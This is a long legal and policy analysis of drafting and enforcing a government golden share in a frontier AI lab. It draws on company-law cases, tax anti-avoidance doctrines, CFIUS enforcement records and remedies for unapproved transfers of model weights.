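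In 2004 the government sold the special share and most of the ordinary shares to a private company, Belize Telecom, which appointed all eight directors. Belize Telecom defaulted on its loans within a year, and the government took back many of the ordinary shares. That left Belize Telecom with the special share but less than 37.5% of the capital, so nobody had the power to remove the two extra directors. Belize Telecom argued that the two could stay until they resigned, died or were disqualified, for example by bankruptcy.

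The case reached the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Belize. In *Attorney General of Belize & Ors v Belize Telecom Ltd & Anor* (2009), Hoffmann concluded that the articles meant the two directors lost their seats when the shareholding behind their appointment fell below 37.5%. He accepted that when articles do not provide for an event, the usual inference is that nothing happens. But these articles carefully matched the special shareholder's powers to the size of its stake, and directors whom nobody could remove would defeat that scheme. He treated the only question as what a reasonable reader would understand the whole document to mean.

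That reader knows only what the public could know, because anyone can inspect a company's articles. Hoffmann took account of the privatisation, which everyone in Belize knew about, but a court would normally ignore facts known only to the people who set up the company. A minister who had privately agreed with a lab's founders that "disposal" included licences probably could not rely on that agreement to interpret the articles.

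The decision is less helpful to a special shareholder than it may seem, because the unwritten term removed directors whom the shareholder had appointed. It did not add to the list of acts that needed consent.

English judges were also unsure how far Hoffmann had replaced the older, stricter tests for implying a term, and The In-House Lawyer discusses two 2012 decisions on the question. The UK Supreme Court settled it in *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015). The retailer had paid a quarter's rent in advance, ended its lease partway through the quarter and asked for a refund for the remaining days. The lease did not mention a refund, and the court refused to imply a right to one. It held that Hoffmann's judgment had not relaxed the older tests. A term must either be so obvious that it goes without saying or be necessary for the contract to work, and fairness is not enough. Bishop (2022)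 writes that courts imply terms into articles only in "certain limited cases".

An English court would therefore be unlikely to add licences to limb (2), since the limb works without them. It might be more willing than a Delaware court to treat the loss of the subsidiary with the computers as a disposal, because that only requires reading a word already in the clause broadly. The Newlab manoeuvre is also harder in England, where companies seldom merge in the Delaware way. They more often add a new parent company, which leaves the old company and its special share in place.

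### Rewriting limb (2)

In the original sample clause, the opening line and the last two limbs read:

> Without the prior written consent of the Special Shareholder:
>
> (2) neither the Company nor any company it controls may make a disposal of 25 per cent or more of the group's net assets or of its average profits over the last three financial years;
>
> (3) no change to this clause shall take effect.

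A version that takes account of the cases might read:

> Without the Special Shareholder's prior written consent, directly or indirectly, and whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, scheme of arrangement, operation of law or otherwise:
>
> (2) neither the Company nor any company it controls may make a disposal of assets that account for 25 per cent or more of the group's net assets or turnover;
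>
> (3) nothing may change or remove this clause, cancel or convert the Special Share, end the Company's existence or move its place of incorporation.
>
> A "disposal" includes any step by which a person outside the group comes to own an asset, or to control a subsidiary that owns it, even if that subsidiary owns the asset throughout.

The new limb (3) blocks the Newlab merger on two grounds, because it would end the lab's existence and convert the special share into a dollar. The definition of a disposal deals with the *Meso Scale* problem. A turnover test replaces the unworkable profits test.

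The rewritten limb (2) still does not cover a licence under which the lab keeps its weights and sends out a copy. "Or otherwise" covers other ways of making a disposal, and a Delaware court would probably not extend it to an act that is not a disposal. The government would need limb (2B) to cover such a licence.

The broader wording would also require the lab's lawyers to check every reorganisation against it. The 25% threshold exempts most reorganisations, and transfers between wholly owned subsidiaries stay within the group.

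### Where the lab is incorporated

American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's charter. Delaware case law would therefore govern the charter of a lab incorporated in Delaware but based in San Francisco, even if a California court would treat reverse triangular mergers differently. Another state's law may govern the lab's licences and hosting contracts, so the same words could have a different effect in those agreements.

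A government can seldom choose where an existing lab is incorporated, so drafting for the strictest court would be safest. Wording explicit enough for Delaware should also work in England, but a clause that relied on an English judge to fill a gap could fail in Delaware. Delaware's strictness also helps both sides, because a lab's directors can more easily predict which deals need consent.

The government should also make sure that the lab cannot move to a state with less favourable law. U.S. Steel's charter requires consent for a change of domicile only if the company leaves the United States. A move from Delaware to Texas would not need consent under that item, though it probably would under another if the company replaced its charter as part of the move.

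## Can a general anti-avoidance rule catch what the drafters did not foresee?

Each limb added so far covers a route that someone had already thought of, and the lab's lawyers may find one that no limb covers. Tax authorities have faced this problem for about a century and have responded with anti-avoidance rules, which apply to the substance or purpose of an arrangement and not only to its legal form.

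### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. If United had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a new company, Averill, on September 18, and United transferred the shares to it three days later. On September 24 she dissolved Averill and took the shares. She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which meant a much smaller tax bill.

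Gregory relied on an exemption for corporate reorganizations and followed its wording exactly. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that people may legally arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it held that the exemption was for reorganizing a business, and Averill had never had one. Gregory therefore owed tax as if United had paid her a dividend.

Britain's highest court took a similar position in *Ramsay* (1981). A farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The scheme produced a loss that counted for tax and a nearly equal gain that supposedly did not. The judges looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss. British courts have since explained *Ramsay* as a way of reading tax statutes according to their purpose.

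### Three tests for joining steps together

American courts have developed three tests for treating several steps as one transaction. Vasquez (2008), a lawyer at the US tax authority, set them out in a memo about a group of companies that bought goods at list price and later got part of the money back. The companies wanted to deduct the full list price as a cost. The tests are:

- binding commitment: when the first step happened, someone was already legally bound to take the later one;
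- end result: the parties planned the steps from the start as parts of a single transaction;
- mutual interdependence: a step would have been pointless unless the others followed.

Steps that meet any one of the tests can be treated as a single transaction. Vasquez concluded that the purchase and the refund were a single transaction, so the companies could deduct only what they had actually paid. According to The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine*, courts seldom use the binding-commitment test, and it is the easiest to avoid because the parties can leave the later steps out of the contract.

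### A licence in March, forty hires in April, a stake in June

Suppose a foreign company licenses an older model from the sample lab in March. The model is too weak to be a protected asset. In April the company hires 40 of the lab's 200 researchers, and in June it buys 9% of the lab's votes from existing shareholders.

The original sample clause requires no consent for any of this. Limb (2D), on hiring, covers the licence only if the lab granted it "in connection with the hiring", and does not define that connection. The three tests could supply a definition, but their answers depend on the evidence:

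| What the evidence shows | Binding commitment | End result | Mutual interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March contract commits the company to make the job offers and buy the stake | Met | Met | Probably met |
| A board paper from March plans all three steps, but no contract mentions the last two | Not met | Met | Met if the licence was worth little without the staff |
| The licence was useful by itself, the researchers applied for advertised jobs, and a retiring investor offered the shares | Not met | Not met | Not met |

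Even in the first row, the commitment binds only the buyer, because nobody can commit 40 researchers to accept. The interdependence test can also miss a deal whose parts could each go ahead alone. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer had options over three parcels of land and could exercise each one separately, depending on funding from Congress, so the court declined to treat the purchases as one transaction. A foreign company could likewise argue that the licence, the researchers and the shares were each worth having alone.

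A longer gap between steps also makes them harder to treat as one transaction, and negotiations alone have often not been enough to link them, according to Wood LLP. But courts have joined steps that were months apart. In 1973 McDonald's paid a group of franchise owners in shares, which they sold about six months later. A federal appeals court treated the payment and the sale as one transaction, even though no contract obliged the owners to sell.

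The end-result test seems most useful for limb (2D), because it would connect the licence to the hiring in the second row. It helps much less with the original sample clause, because joining steps in a special share helps only if some trigger covers the combined result. If the government proves that all three steps were one plan, the foreign company has acquired an older model, 40 researchers and 9% of the votes in a single transaction. The votes are still below the 15% cap, and the transaction is still not a disposal of a quarter of the lab's assets. Gregory, by contrast, lost because her steps added up to a dividend, and the tax code already had a rule for dividends.

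### Economic substance and double reasonableness

In 2010 Congress wrote a broader test into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the economic substance doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If the transaction fails the test, the taxpayer normally owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not adequately disclose the transaction.

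This test would be nearly useless in a special share. Many tax schemes do little except save tax, so a court can disregard them without affecting any real business. But a licence-and-hire deal has an obvious commercial purpose, and the harm comes from its substance, because the buyer ends up with a team and technology it did not have before.

The UK's general anti-abuse rule is a better model because it compares an arrangement with what the law was meant to do. It applies only if a main purpose of the arrangement was to get a tax advantage and the arrangement is "abusive". The explanatory notes to the *Finance Act 2013* define an abusive arrangement as one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax rules.

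Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The taxpayer wins if a sensible person could think the scheme reasonable, even if the judge does not. The rule is therefore meant for extreme cases. Its penalty can reach 60% of the tax at stake, according to Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*.

An advisory panel gives its opinion before HMRC, the British tax authority, can make a final decision to apply the rule. The first opinion, in July 2017, concerned a scheme to reward employees with gold bullion. By June 2022 the panel had published 19 opinions, and at least 80% of them were about contrived employment schemes, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). Because most of the published cases are variations on one idea, they are weak evidence that the rule catches schemes its drafters did not foresee, although it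 may also have deterred other schemes.

### Counting a slow build-up of shares

Section 382 of the US tax code uses a numerical test to address a narrower problem, the risk that a profitable buyer will acquire a loss-making company just so that it can use the past losses to reduce its tax. It limits the use of those losses after an "ownership change", which happens when holders of 5% or more have together increased their stakes by more than 50 percentage points, normally within three years.

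For each holder, the increase is the present stake minus the lowest stake in the period. One holder's sales do not cancel another's purchases. The rules treat most smaller holders as one holder, do the same for some groups that coordinate their purchases, and attribute a company's shares to the people who own the company. They can also treat an option as exercised if a principal purpose of the option was to avoid an ownership change. Percentages are based on the value of the shares, so non-voting shares usually count. Meta's non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI would count as 49%.

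Suppose four unconnected foreign funds have the following stakes in the sample lab. Fund D owns nothing yet but has an option to buy existing shares.

| Fund | Stake three years ago | Lowest stake since | Stake now | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 14% | 10 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13 |
| C | 12% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 14% if it exercises the option | 14 |

No fund reaches the 15% cap in limb (1). The funds' combined increase is 23 percentage points without the option and 37 with it. Neither figure is large enough for an ownership change under section 382, but a special share could set a lower limit, such as 25 points for all foreign holders combined. The lab would then need consent if the option counted.

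A loss-making American lab already has good reason to keep this count. If the sample lab's tax losses were $8 billion a year, three years of losses could eventually save it about $5 billion in tax at the 21% federal rate. Some companies with large past losses go further and deter anyone from reaching a 5% stake without the board's approval. Investors will evidently accept a strict ownership rule if they can calculate its result.

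Foreign holders could still get around the three-year window by adding 24 points every three years, which would give them 72% after nine. The clause would therefore also need a limit on their total holding. BAE dropped its own limit of this kind because a buyer could breach it just because other people had bought shares. The lab could reduce this unfairness by publishing a running total of foreign holdings and applying the limit only to purchases by holders of 5% or more.

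This method also works only for quantities that share a common unit. A 9% stake, 40 researchers and an old model can't be added together, so the method can't replace the step tests in the earlier example.

### The CFIUS rule against evasion

Under its anti-avoidance rule, CFIUS may review any arrangement with a structure "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the law on foreign investment. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives two examples, and in both a foreign company secretly gives money to an American citizen, who buys shares on its behalf.

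These are simple cases of a false name, which a drafter could cover by defining indirect ownership. Neither resembles a series of real deals that together achieve what one prohibited deal would have.

There is little public sign that CFIUS has relied on the rule. It lists nine penalties since 2018 and describes none as punishment for evasion. The closest may be a $1.25 million penalty in 2024 for a filing with forged documents and false statements about who was funding the deal. In another 2024 case, a company's majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors, which left its government security committee unable to function. CFIUS treated this as a breach of the company's security agreement and imposed an $8.5 million penalty. It could do so under a specific promise, without the general rule, even though the agreement's drafters may not have expected anyone to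 break the promise in that way.

The list is not conclusive, because CFIUS reviews are confidential and the evasion rule gives CFIUS power to review a deal rather than creating a separate offence. CFIUS may have used the rule to open reviews that never became public.

CFIUS uses a date instead of a test of purpose for one kind of deal splitting. An investor might buy 25% of a company on July 1 but postpone acquiring control rights. The Treasury says, in an answer quoted by Covington (2023), that the deal completes on July 1, when the first shares change hands. Splitting the deal therefore does not delay the filing deadline.

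### What a special shareholder lacks

A tax authority has statutory backing. Taxpayers must file returns and disclose certain schemes, and courts can draw on decades of cases. CFIUS can also rely on the government's lawyers. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to make the Chinese group Suirui sell Jupiter Systems, the first federal court case to enforce a presidential order of this kind, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The National Law Review notes that the deal had closed nearly six years earlier.

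A special shareholder relies mainly on the contract in the company's articles. A Delaware judge who treats each legal step as independently significant, as in the merger cases, starts from nearly the opposite position to the judges in *Gregory*. Delaware courts can treat several steps as one transaction when they interpret a contract, but they want evidence of a plan. In a 2011 case, Liberty Media's bondholders argued that four disposals over about seven years amounted to disposing of substantially all the company's assets. The courts refused to add them together because each had been a separate decision.

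The drafter can reduce this difference by writing the step tests and the clause's purpose into the articles. Rolls-Royce's articles already add connected disposals together, but only to compare the total with a size threshold.

Timing is a harder problem, because a tax authority usually examines a scheme after it has happened and can correct a mistake by collecting money. A special share has to work before the lab signs, since copied weights may be impossible to recover. Tax cases also involve many taxpayers, so each decision helps others predict the next one. A special share in one lab might produce a handful of disputes in a decade, and the lab would probably want to keep them secret. HMRC publishes panel opinions only when it can anonymise them, according to its *Tax avoidance* (2017), but opinions about a single lab could hardly be anonymised.

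### The case for certainty

Investors pay less for shares if a minister might block a future deal for reasons they cannot predict. Nobody has measured this discount for a frontier lab, since no American lab appears to have issued a special share. But it would most hurt labs that need to raise money every year, like the sample lab.

European judges have objected to vague golden shares for a related reason. In 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Anyone who wanted to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company needed a minister's approval, and the rules gave investors no objective indication of when he would refuse. On the same day the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. These mainly protected specific assets such as pipelines, set short deadlines for the minister to object, and let a court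 review his decision. France's veto failed even though its triggers were exact percentages, because the rules stated no grounds for refusal. The sample clause doesn't state any grounds either, and an EU government that copied it would probably have to add some.

Officials might also apply a broad clause to deals it was not meant to cover. CFIUS has asserted jurisdiction over a wider range of deals in recent years, according to Lawfare, even though its regulations are far more detailed than a special share is likely to be. A vague clause would make threats like the one over Granite City more effective, because the company's lawyers could not confidently advise it to refuse.

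Some critics reject any golden share in an AI company, however well it is defined. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that outright state ownership and softer equity stakes would both replace market competition with political decisions. He prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply to everyone. In a later piece, the R Street Institute cites Renault, where in 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%, then used the extra votes to defeat a board-backed proposal to keep one vote per share. The institute asks whether officials with a golden share would put similar pressure on an AI model's outputs and content policies.

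Renault is an imperfect comparison, because France used ordinary votes it had bought, not a veto over listed acts. If anything, that difference makes a broad veto look more worrying. France had to spend $1.3 billion to win one argument, whereas a minister with an open-ended clause could, without spending anything, hold up a lab's next licence until the lab changed an unrelated policy.

### The case for breadth

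A careful buyer can learn exactly how far it can go from a precise clause, such as the one-fifth test in limb (2D). AI companies also invent new kinds of deal faster than governments can negotiate changes to a lab's articles. A drafter in 2020 would probably not have thought of licence-and-hire deals, which became common from 2024. Shareholders, including investors who stood to profit from them, would have had to approve any change to the articles to cover these deals.

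A broad rule can also help a lab that is not trying to avoid the veto. If the government relies on a precise clause alone, it has to list everything that might matter, and the lab then needs consent for many harmless deals. Adding an anti-avoidance rule could let the government accept a shorter list with higher thresholds.

### A purpose test beside bright lines

American rules on reporting cash show how the two can work together. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and eCFR's *Structured transactions* also bars anyone from structuring transactions for the purpose of evading those reports. A shopkeeper who pays in $9,000 a day because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong. Someone who divides $90,000 into ten deposits to avoid the report has broken the law. For a special share, a similar limb might read:

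> (2F) the Company may not take part in an arrangement if:
>
> (a) the arrangement would give a person outside the group substantially the same control, access or technology as an act that needs consent under this clause; and
>
> (b) a main purpose of any party is to avoid the need for that consent.
>
> An "arrangement" includes any steps that a party planned together, or that would have made little commercial sense on their own. Steps that benefit the same person within 12 months form one arrangement unless the Company shows otherwise.
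>
> This limb does not apply to anything in the Schedule of safe harbours, or to an arrangement that the Special Shareholder has cleared after the Company disclosed the material facts known to it.
>
> If the Company and the Special Shareholder disagree about whether this limb applies, a panel decides within 15 business days, and the Company must wait for its decision.

Paragraph (a) compares the combined result with acts already on the list, which the step tests do not do. It does not let the government object to something entirely new. In the March-to-June example, the government would have to show that an older model and 40 researchers gave the foreign company substantially what it would have got from, say, the lab's training records. It might succeed if the 40 had carried out the lab's largest training runs, but probably not if they had worked on speech recognition.

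Paragraph (b) will often be hard to prove. The articles could list warning signs, as the US Treasury's sanctions office does in its guidance on sham transactions. According to Fenwick's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*, the signs include commercially unreasonable transfers and overly complex corporate structures. A lab's list could add a licence fee far above the technology's value, or a stake just below the cap.

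The limb also binds only the lab, which may not know the buyer's plans when it grants the licence in March. The lab could require the buyer to declare in the licence any plans to hire the lab's staff or buy its shares, and keep the right to end the licence if the declaration was false.

### Clearance, safe harbours and the panel

Advance clearance would remove much of the uncertainty. A deal that CFIUS clears gets a "safe harbor", so neither CFIUS nor the President will review it again unless, for example, the parties gave materially false information or broke the conditions. A special shareholder could promise the same, but parties can get clearance only while the office that grants it is open. CFIUS reports that gaps in government funding paused its deadlines for more than 120 days in total in 2025, and that this created uncertainty for investors. The articles should therefore keep deadlines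 running during such gaps and treat silence at the deadline as clearance under limb (2F). Deals within the specific limbs on weights would still need express consent.

Safe harbours in the Schedule would let the lab complete certain transactions without asking first. These could include sales on general terms, transfers between wholly owned subsidiaries, and funding rounds in which each investor gets less than 5% and only financial information. A buyer could try to build a prohibited deal from exempt transactions, so each safe harbour should be narrow enough that using it repeatedly does little harm.

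The choice of panel members could decide how the limb works in practice. HMRC's commissioners appoint the members of the British panel, according to HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) argued that people from that profession would probably tolerate more avoidance than the public would. The problem would be worse for a lab's panel, since many of the people who understand frontier training work for the labs or own shares in them. The government and the lab could each name one member and let those two choose a third, with anyone who has a financial interest in a frontier lab barred from serving.

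A panel also takes time. HMRC normally could not assess the tax until the panel process had finished, and sometimes risked missing its legal deadline (HMRC, 2021). In 2016, Parliament let HMRC make provisional adjustments before then. Murray (2020) argues that later changes to the rule circumvent crucial safeguards. Limb (2F) instead makes the lab wait for the panel, for up to 15 business days. The panel would decide only whether the lab needs consent, and the minister would still decide whether to give it.

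## How would the government learn of a breach, and what could it undo?

A panel can only rule on deals brought to it. The minister is similarly limited, because the clause relies on the lab to ask for consent. If the lab signs a deal without asking, by mistake or on purpose, the government has to find out some other way.

### What the share registers show

Existing special share arrangements mostly provide information about shareholders. Rolls-Royce's board can ask anyone who has notified it of a stake of 3% or more to declare whether they are foreign and to provide evidence. The board may assume that all other shares are British-held unless a director has reason to believe otherwise.

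BAE Systems goes further. Its directors normally cannot register a new shareholder without a declaration of whether the shares will be foreign-held, and they can require any holder to make a new declaration within 21 days. If they suspect that a share is foreign-held and the holder cannot convince them otherwise, they must treat it as foreign-held. They keep a separate register of such shares.

Neither system would reveal much of what matters at a lab. A licensee or cloud company need not own any shares, so the directors would have no reason to question it. The register would also stay the same if 40 researchers resigned or the lab moved its weights to a new host.

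### Reports, audits and an observer

CFIUS has more ways to watch a company once it has approved a deal on conditions. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists regular reports, a duty to report suspected violations, inspections and outside audits. Some companies must also accept a security officer or board observer whom the government has approved. A lab's special share could borrow these tools:

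> The Company must:
>
> (a) tell the Special Shareholder within one business day of learning or suspecting that anyone has obtained a protected asset without consent;
>
> (b) report each quarter on its licences of protected assets, the sites and operators that host them, and the number of research staff who have joined each employer;
>
> (c) keep a secure log of every copy, transfer and key release, and let an auditor approved by the Special Shareholder inspect it at any time; and
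>
> (d) let the Special Shareholder's observer attend board meetings and read the board's papers.

The quarterly report would reveal a new host or a series of resignations, but up to three months late. The log gives the auditor evidence that does not depend on what managers report. The observer is the most likely to hear of a licence before the lab signs it, although managers could keep a small deal off the board's agenda. The board would also need to exclude the observer from some discussions, such as whether to sue the government.

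These duties are only as effective as the checks on compliance. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but it made only 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. Several visits found breaches, yet CFIUS does not appear to have imposed any penalties that year, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Pillsbury cautions that CFIUS may have imposed penalties without disclosing them.

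A government can also find out years late. In 2020 the Chinese group Suirui paid $7.5 million for Jupiter Systems, a small Californian company whose video-wall equipment the American military uses. Neither company told CFIUS, which learned of the deal only in 2024, according to The Wire China. CFIUS's first emails to Jupiter bounced because the chief executive had left.

Penalties for failing to report can be slow too. In October 2026 the Treasury fined the American company Amidi $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's investment of about $92,000 in a Chinese AI company almost 18 months earlier (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026)). The fine was more than twice the investment, but the Chinese company had received the money long before.

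### Selling the shares back

When Rolls-Royce's board learns that a foreign person has reached the 15% cap, it must serve a notice. The holder then has 21 days to sell enough shares to comply with the cap, unless the board allows longer. Until then, the holder cannot vote the shares or transfer them for any other purpose. If the holder does not sell, the board sells the shares on the best terms it considers practicable and passes on the proceeds, less its costs.

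In the meantime, whoever chairs the shareholders' meeting can cast the shares' votes freely. That would be risky at a lab, because a chair who had invited the investor in could vote the shares as the investor wished. BAE's rule, under which the shares carry no votes, is safer.

A forced sale is easiest when the shares trade every day. A 20% stake in an unlisted lab might attract only a few buyers, some of them foreign.

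The Jupiter case shows how long a sale can take even when the President has ordered it. In July 2025 Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026, and Suirui missed it. The department sued six days later. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company.

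On May 26 a judge put Jupiter under a receiver, an outsider who runs the company for the court. The judge thought no milder remedy would deal with the risk during the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) notes that monitoring and reporting would have left Suirui in control. Suirui appealed and still owned the shares. In June the receiver expected Jupiter's cash to run out within weeks.

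It is unclear whether Suirui had already obtained Jupiter's software code. Jupiter's former head of sales told The Wire China that Suirui got access to the whole system, including code, but the Jupiter manager told the court that Suirui had not tried to access technical data. Trump's order immediately restricted access to the source code, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), but by then Suirui had owned Jupiter for five years. If Suirui had copied the code, it would still have the copy after selling the shares.

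### Acts that are void from the start

U.S. Steel's charter uses a different remedy. If the company does a listed act without consent, the act is void from the start, so the law treats it as if it never happened. If U.S. Steel sold a steelworks this way, the government could argue that the buyer never became the owner, and the steelworks would still be there to take back.

The wording also makes it harder for a company to argue that everyone later accepted the deal. In a 2018 case about CompoSecure, a maker of metal payment cards, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company's later conduct could not make a contract valid if the company's governing agreement had made it void.

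The wording might be less effective in Britain. Under the Companies Act 2006, an outsider who deals with a company in good faith can generally rely on the directors' authority, even if the articles limit it. Knowing about the limit does not by itself show bad faith. A foreign licensee might therefore be able to enforce its licence despite the special share.

Voiding a licence for model weights could backfire. The licence normally contains the licensee's promises to keep the weights secret, not to pass them on, and to delete them when the licence ends. If the whole licence is void, those promises may be void too, while the licensee still has a working copy of the weights. The lab should therefore get the promises in a separate agreement before it delivers anything.

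### Are fines enough?

A special share does not by itself give the government the power to fine a company. The American government can fine U.S. Steel because the company also signed a national security agreement, and CFIUS can penalise breaches of such agreements. The table shows some of the penalties CFIUS has published.

| Year | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late | $60 million |
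| 2024 | The parties to a purchase failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million, and the foreign buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary holding them |
| 2023 | A company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website | $990,000 |
| 2023 | Parties to two separate deals missed deadlines for the foreign buyer to sell | $200,000 and $100,000 |
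| 2019 | A party failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data | $750,000 |

CFIUS responded to some breaches with only a letter. In one case, a party violated a CFIUS order by transferring assets to a foreign-controlled company. CFIUS usually reserves letters for first-time, accidental breaches that did no harm.

Future fines could be much larger. CFIUS has raised its basic maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. For newer agreements, the maximum for a breach can be as high as the value of the deal, which for U.S. Steel was more than $14 billion. CFIUS can also seek an injunction, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*.

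Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*, considers the government's enforcement tools "relatively weak". She asks how the government would make Nippon Steel invest the billions it promised if the company cut spending without approval, especially if it was short of money. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* takes the opposite view, citing CFIUS's statutory powers. Those powers include fines, but a fine would leave a struggling company with even less to invest.

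Her objection applies more to the duty to keep models secure, which costs money every year, than to a ban on sending weights abroad, which the lab can obey by doing nothing.

A fine also has to outweigh what the lab could gain from a deliberate breach. The largest penalty on CFIUS's list, T-Mobile's $60 million, is only 0.3% of the $20 billion a rival might pay for the sample lab's best model. Without a power to fine, the government would have to sue for damages, and the holder of a £1 share with no claim on profits would struggle to show a financial loss. The lab could instead promise, in a separate contract, to pay the government everything it receives from an unapproved deal.

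### A month after the weights have gone

Suppose the sample lab licenses its best model to a foreign company for $2 billion a year and sends it readable weights on March 1, without consent. The auditor finds the transfer in the log, and the government gets to court on April 1.

The court has the most power over the lab. It could order the lab to stop sending updates and technical help, disclose exactly what it sent, and use any right it has to demand deletion. The court might also make the lab put the fees in a separate account until the case ends.

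To get such orders before a full trial, the government would normally have to show a risk of irreparable harm. Freshfields explains that the judge in the Jupiter case found that risk in Suirui's continued control, without proof that Suirui had misused anything. But the government also had a presidential finding that the courts could not review. A special shareholder would have only its contract, so the articles should state that an unapproved delivery causes irreparable harm. Delaware courts often give weight to such statements.

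The foreign company is harder to reach. If it has property or staff in the lab's home country, the court could order it to delete the weights and any models it has developed from them. A loose precedent is a 2021 FTC settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed using its customers' photos. If the company has no such presence, the government would need help from a foreign court, which might refuse to enforce another country's security policy.

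Even a cooperative company could not prove that it had deleted every copy. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, so in a month the company could make more than 150 copies one after another. An inspector can check that the file has gone from a particular server, but cannot rule out a copy on a drive elsewhere.

The orders would still be worth having, because the model will become outdated and the court can stop the lab from sending the next one. But the foreign company could use the copied model in the meantime, and might learn enough from it to improve its own models.

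### Consent before delivery

The veto therefore has to work before the lab sends the weights. If the contract makes delivery conditional on the government's consent, the government can use the waiting period to check who the buyer is and who else might get the weights.

The lab can also grant access in stages. It could start with an interface, then send encrypted weights that run only on sealed hardware, with keys that expire after 30 days. If the buyer broke the terms, the lab would not renew the keys. Unencrypted weights would come last, if at all, because once the buyer has them, the lab has no key to withhold.

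The lab could also share control of these keys with an independent custodian, so that neither could release one alone. This could stop one team from making an unapproved delivery, but it would not stop a lab determined to cheat, since the lab has readable copies on its own training machines.

The articles also have to settle what happens if the government does not reply. Rolls-Royce's rule for its definitions, that silence for 20 business days lets a change go ahead, could also work for share purchases, because the lab can usually force a sale later. It is too risky for readable weights, so a lab's articles might provide:

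> The Special Shareholder must answer a complete request within 20 business days. If it does not:
>
> (a) a purchase of shares may go ahead; but
>
> (b) the Company may not deliver or publish readable weights, and the Special Shareholder must pay the Company an agreed sum for each further day until it answers.

Governments may dislike paragraph (b), but without it the minister could delay without consequence. Hosting that meets the conditions in limb (2C) could keep its shorter limit of ten business days.

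Twenty business days is four weeks, or longer around public holidays. On the $2 billion-a-year licence, four weeks of fees come to about $150 million. The lab would lose only part of that if the licence started later, but a model that stays competitive for only a year would lose about 8% of its useful life. The lab could avoid much of the delay by asking for consent while it is still negotiating. That is harder if it needs money urgently, and some buyers may prefer a rival lab that can deliver at once.
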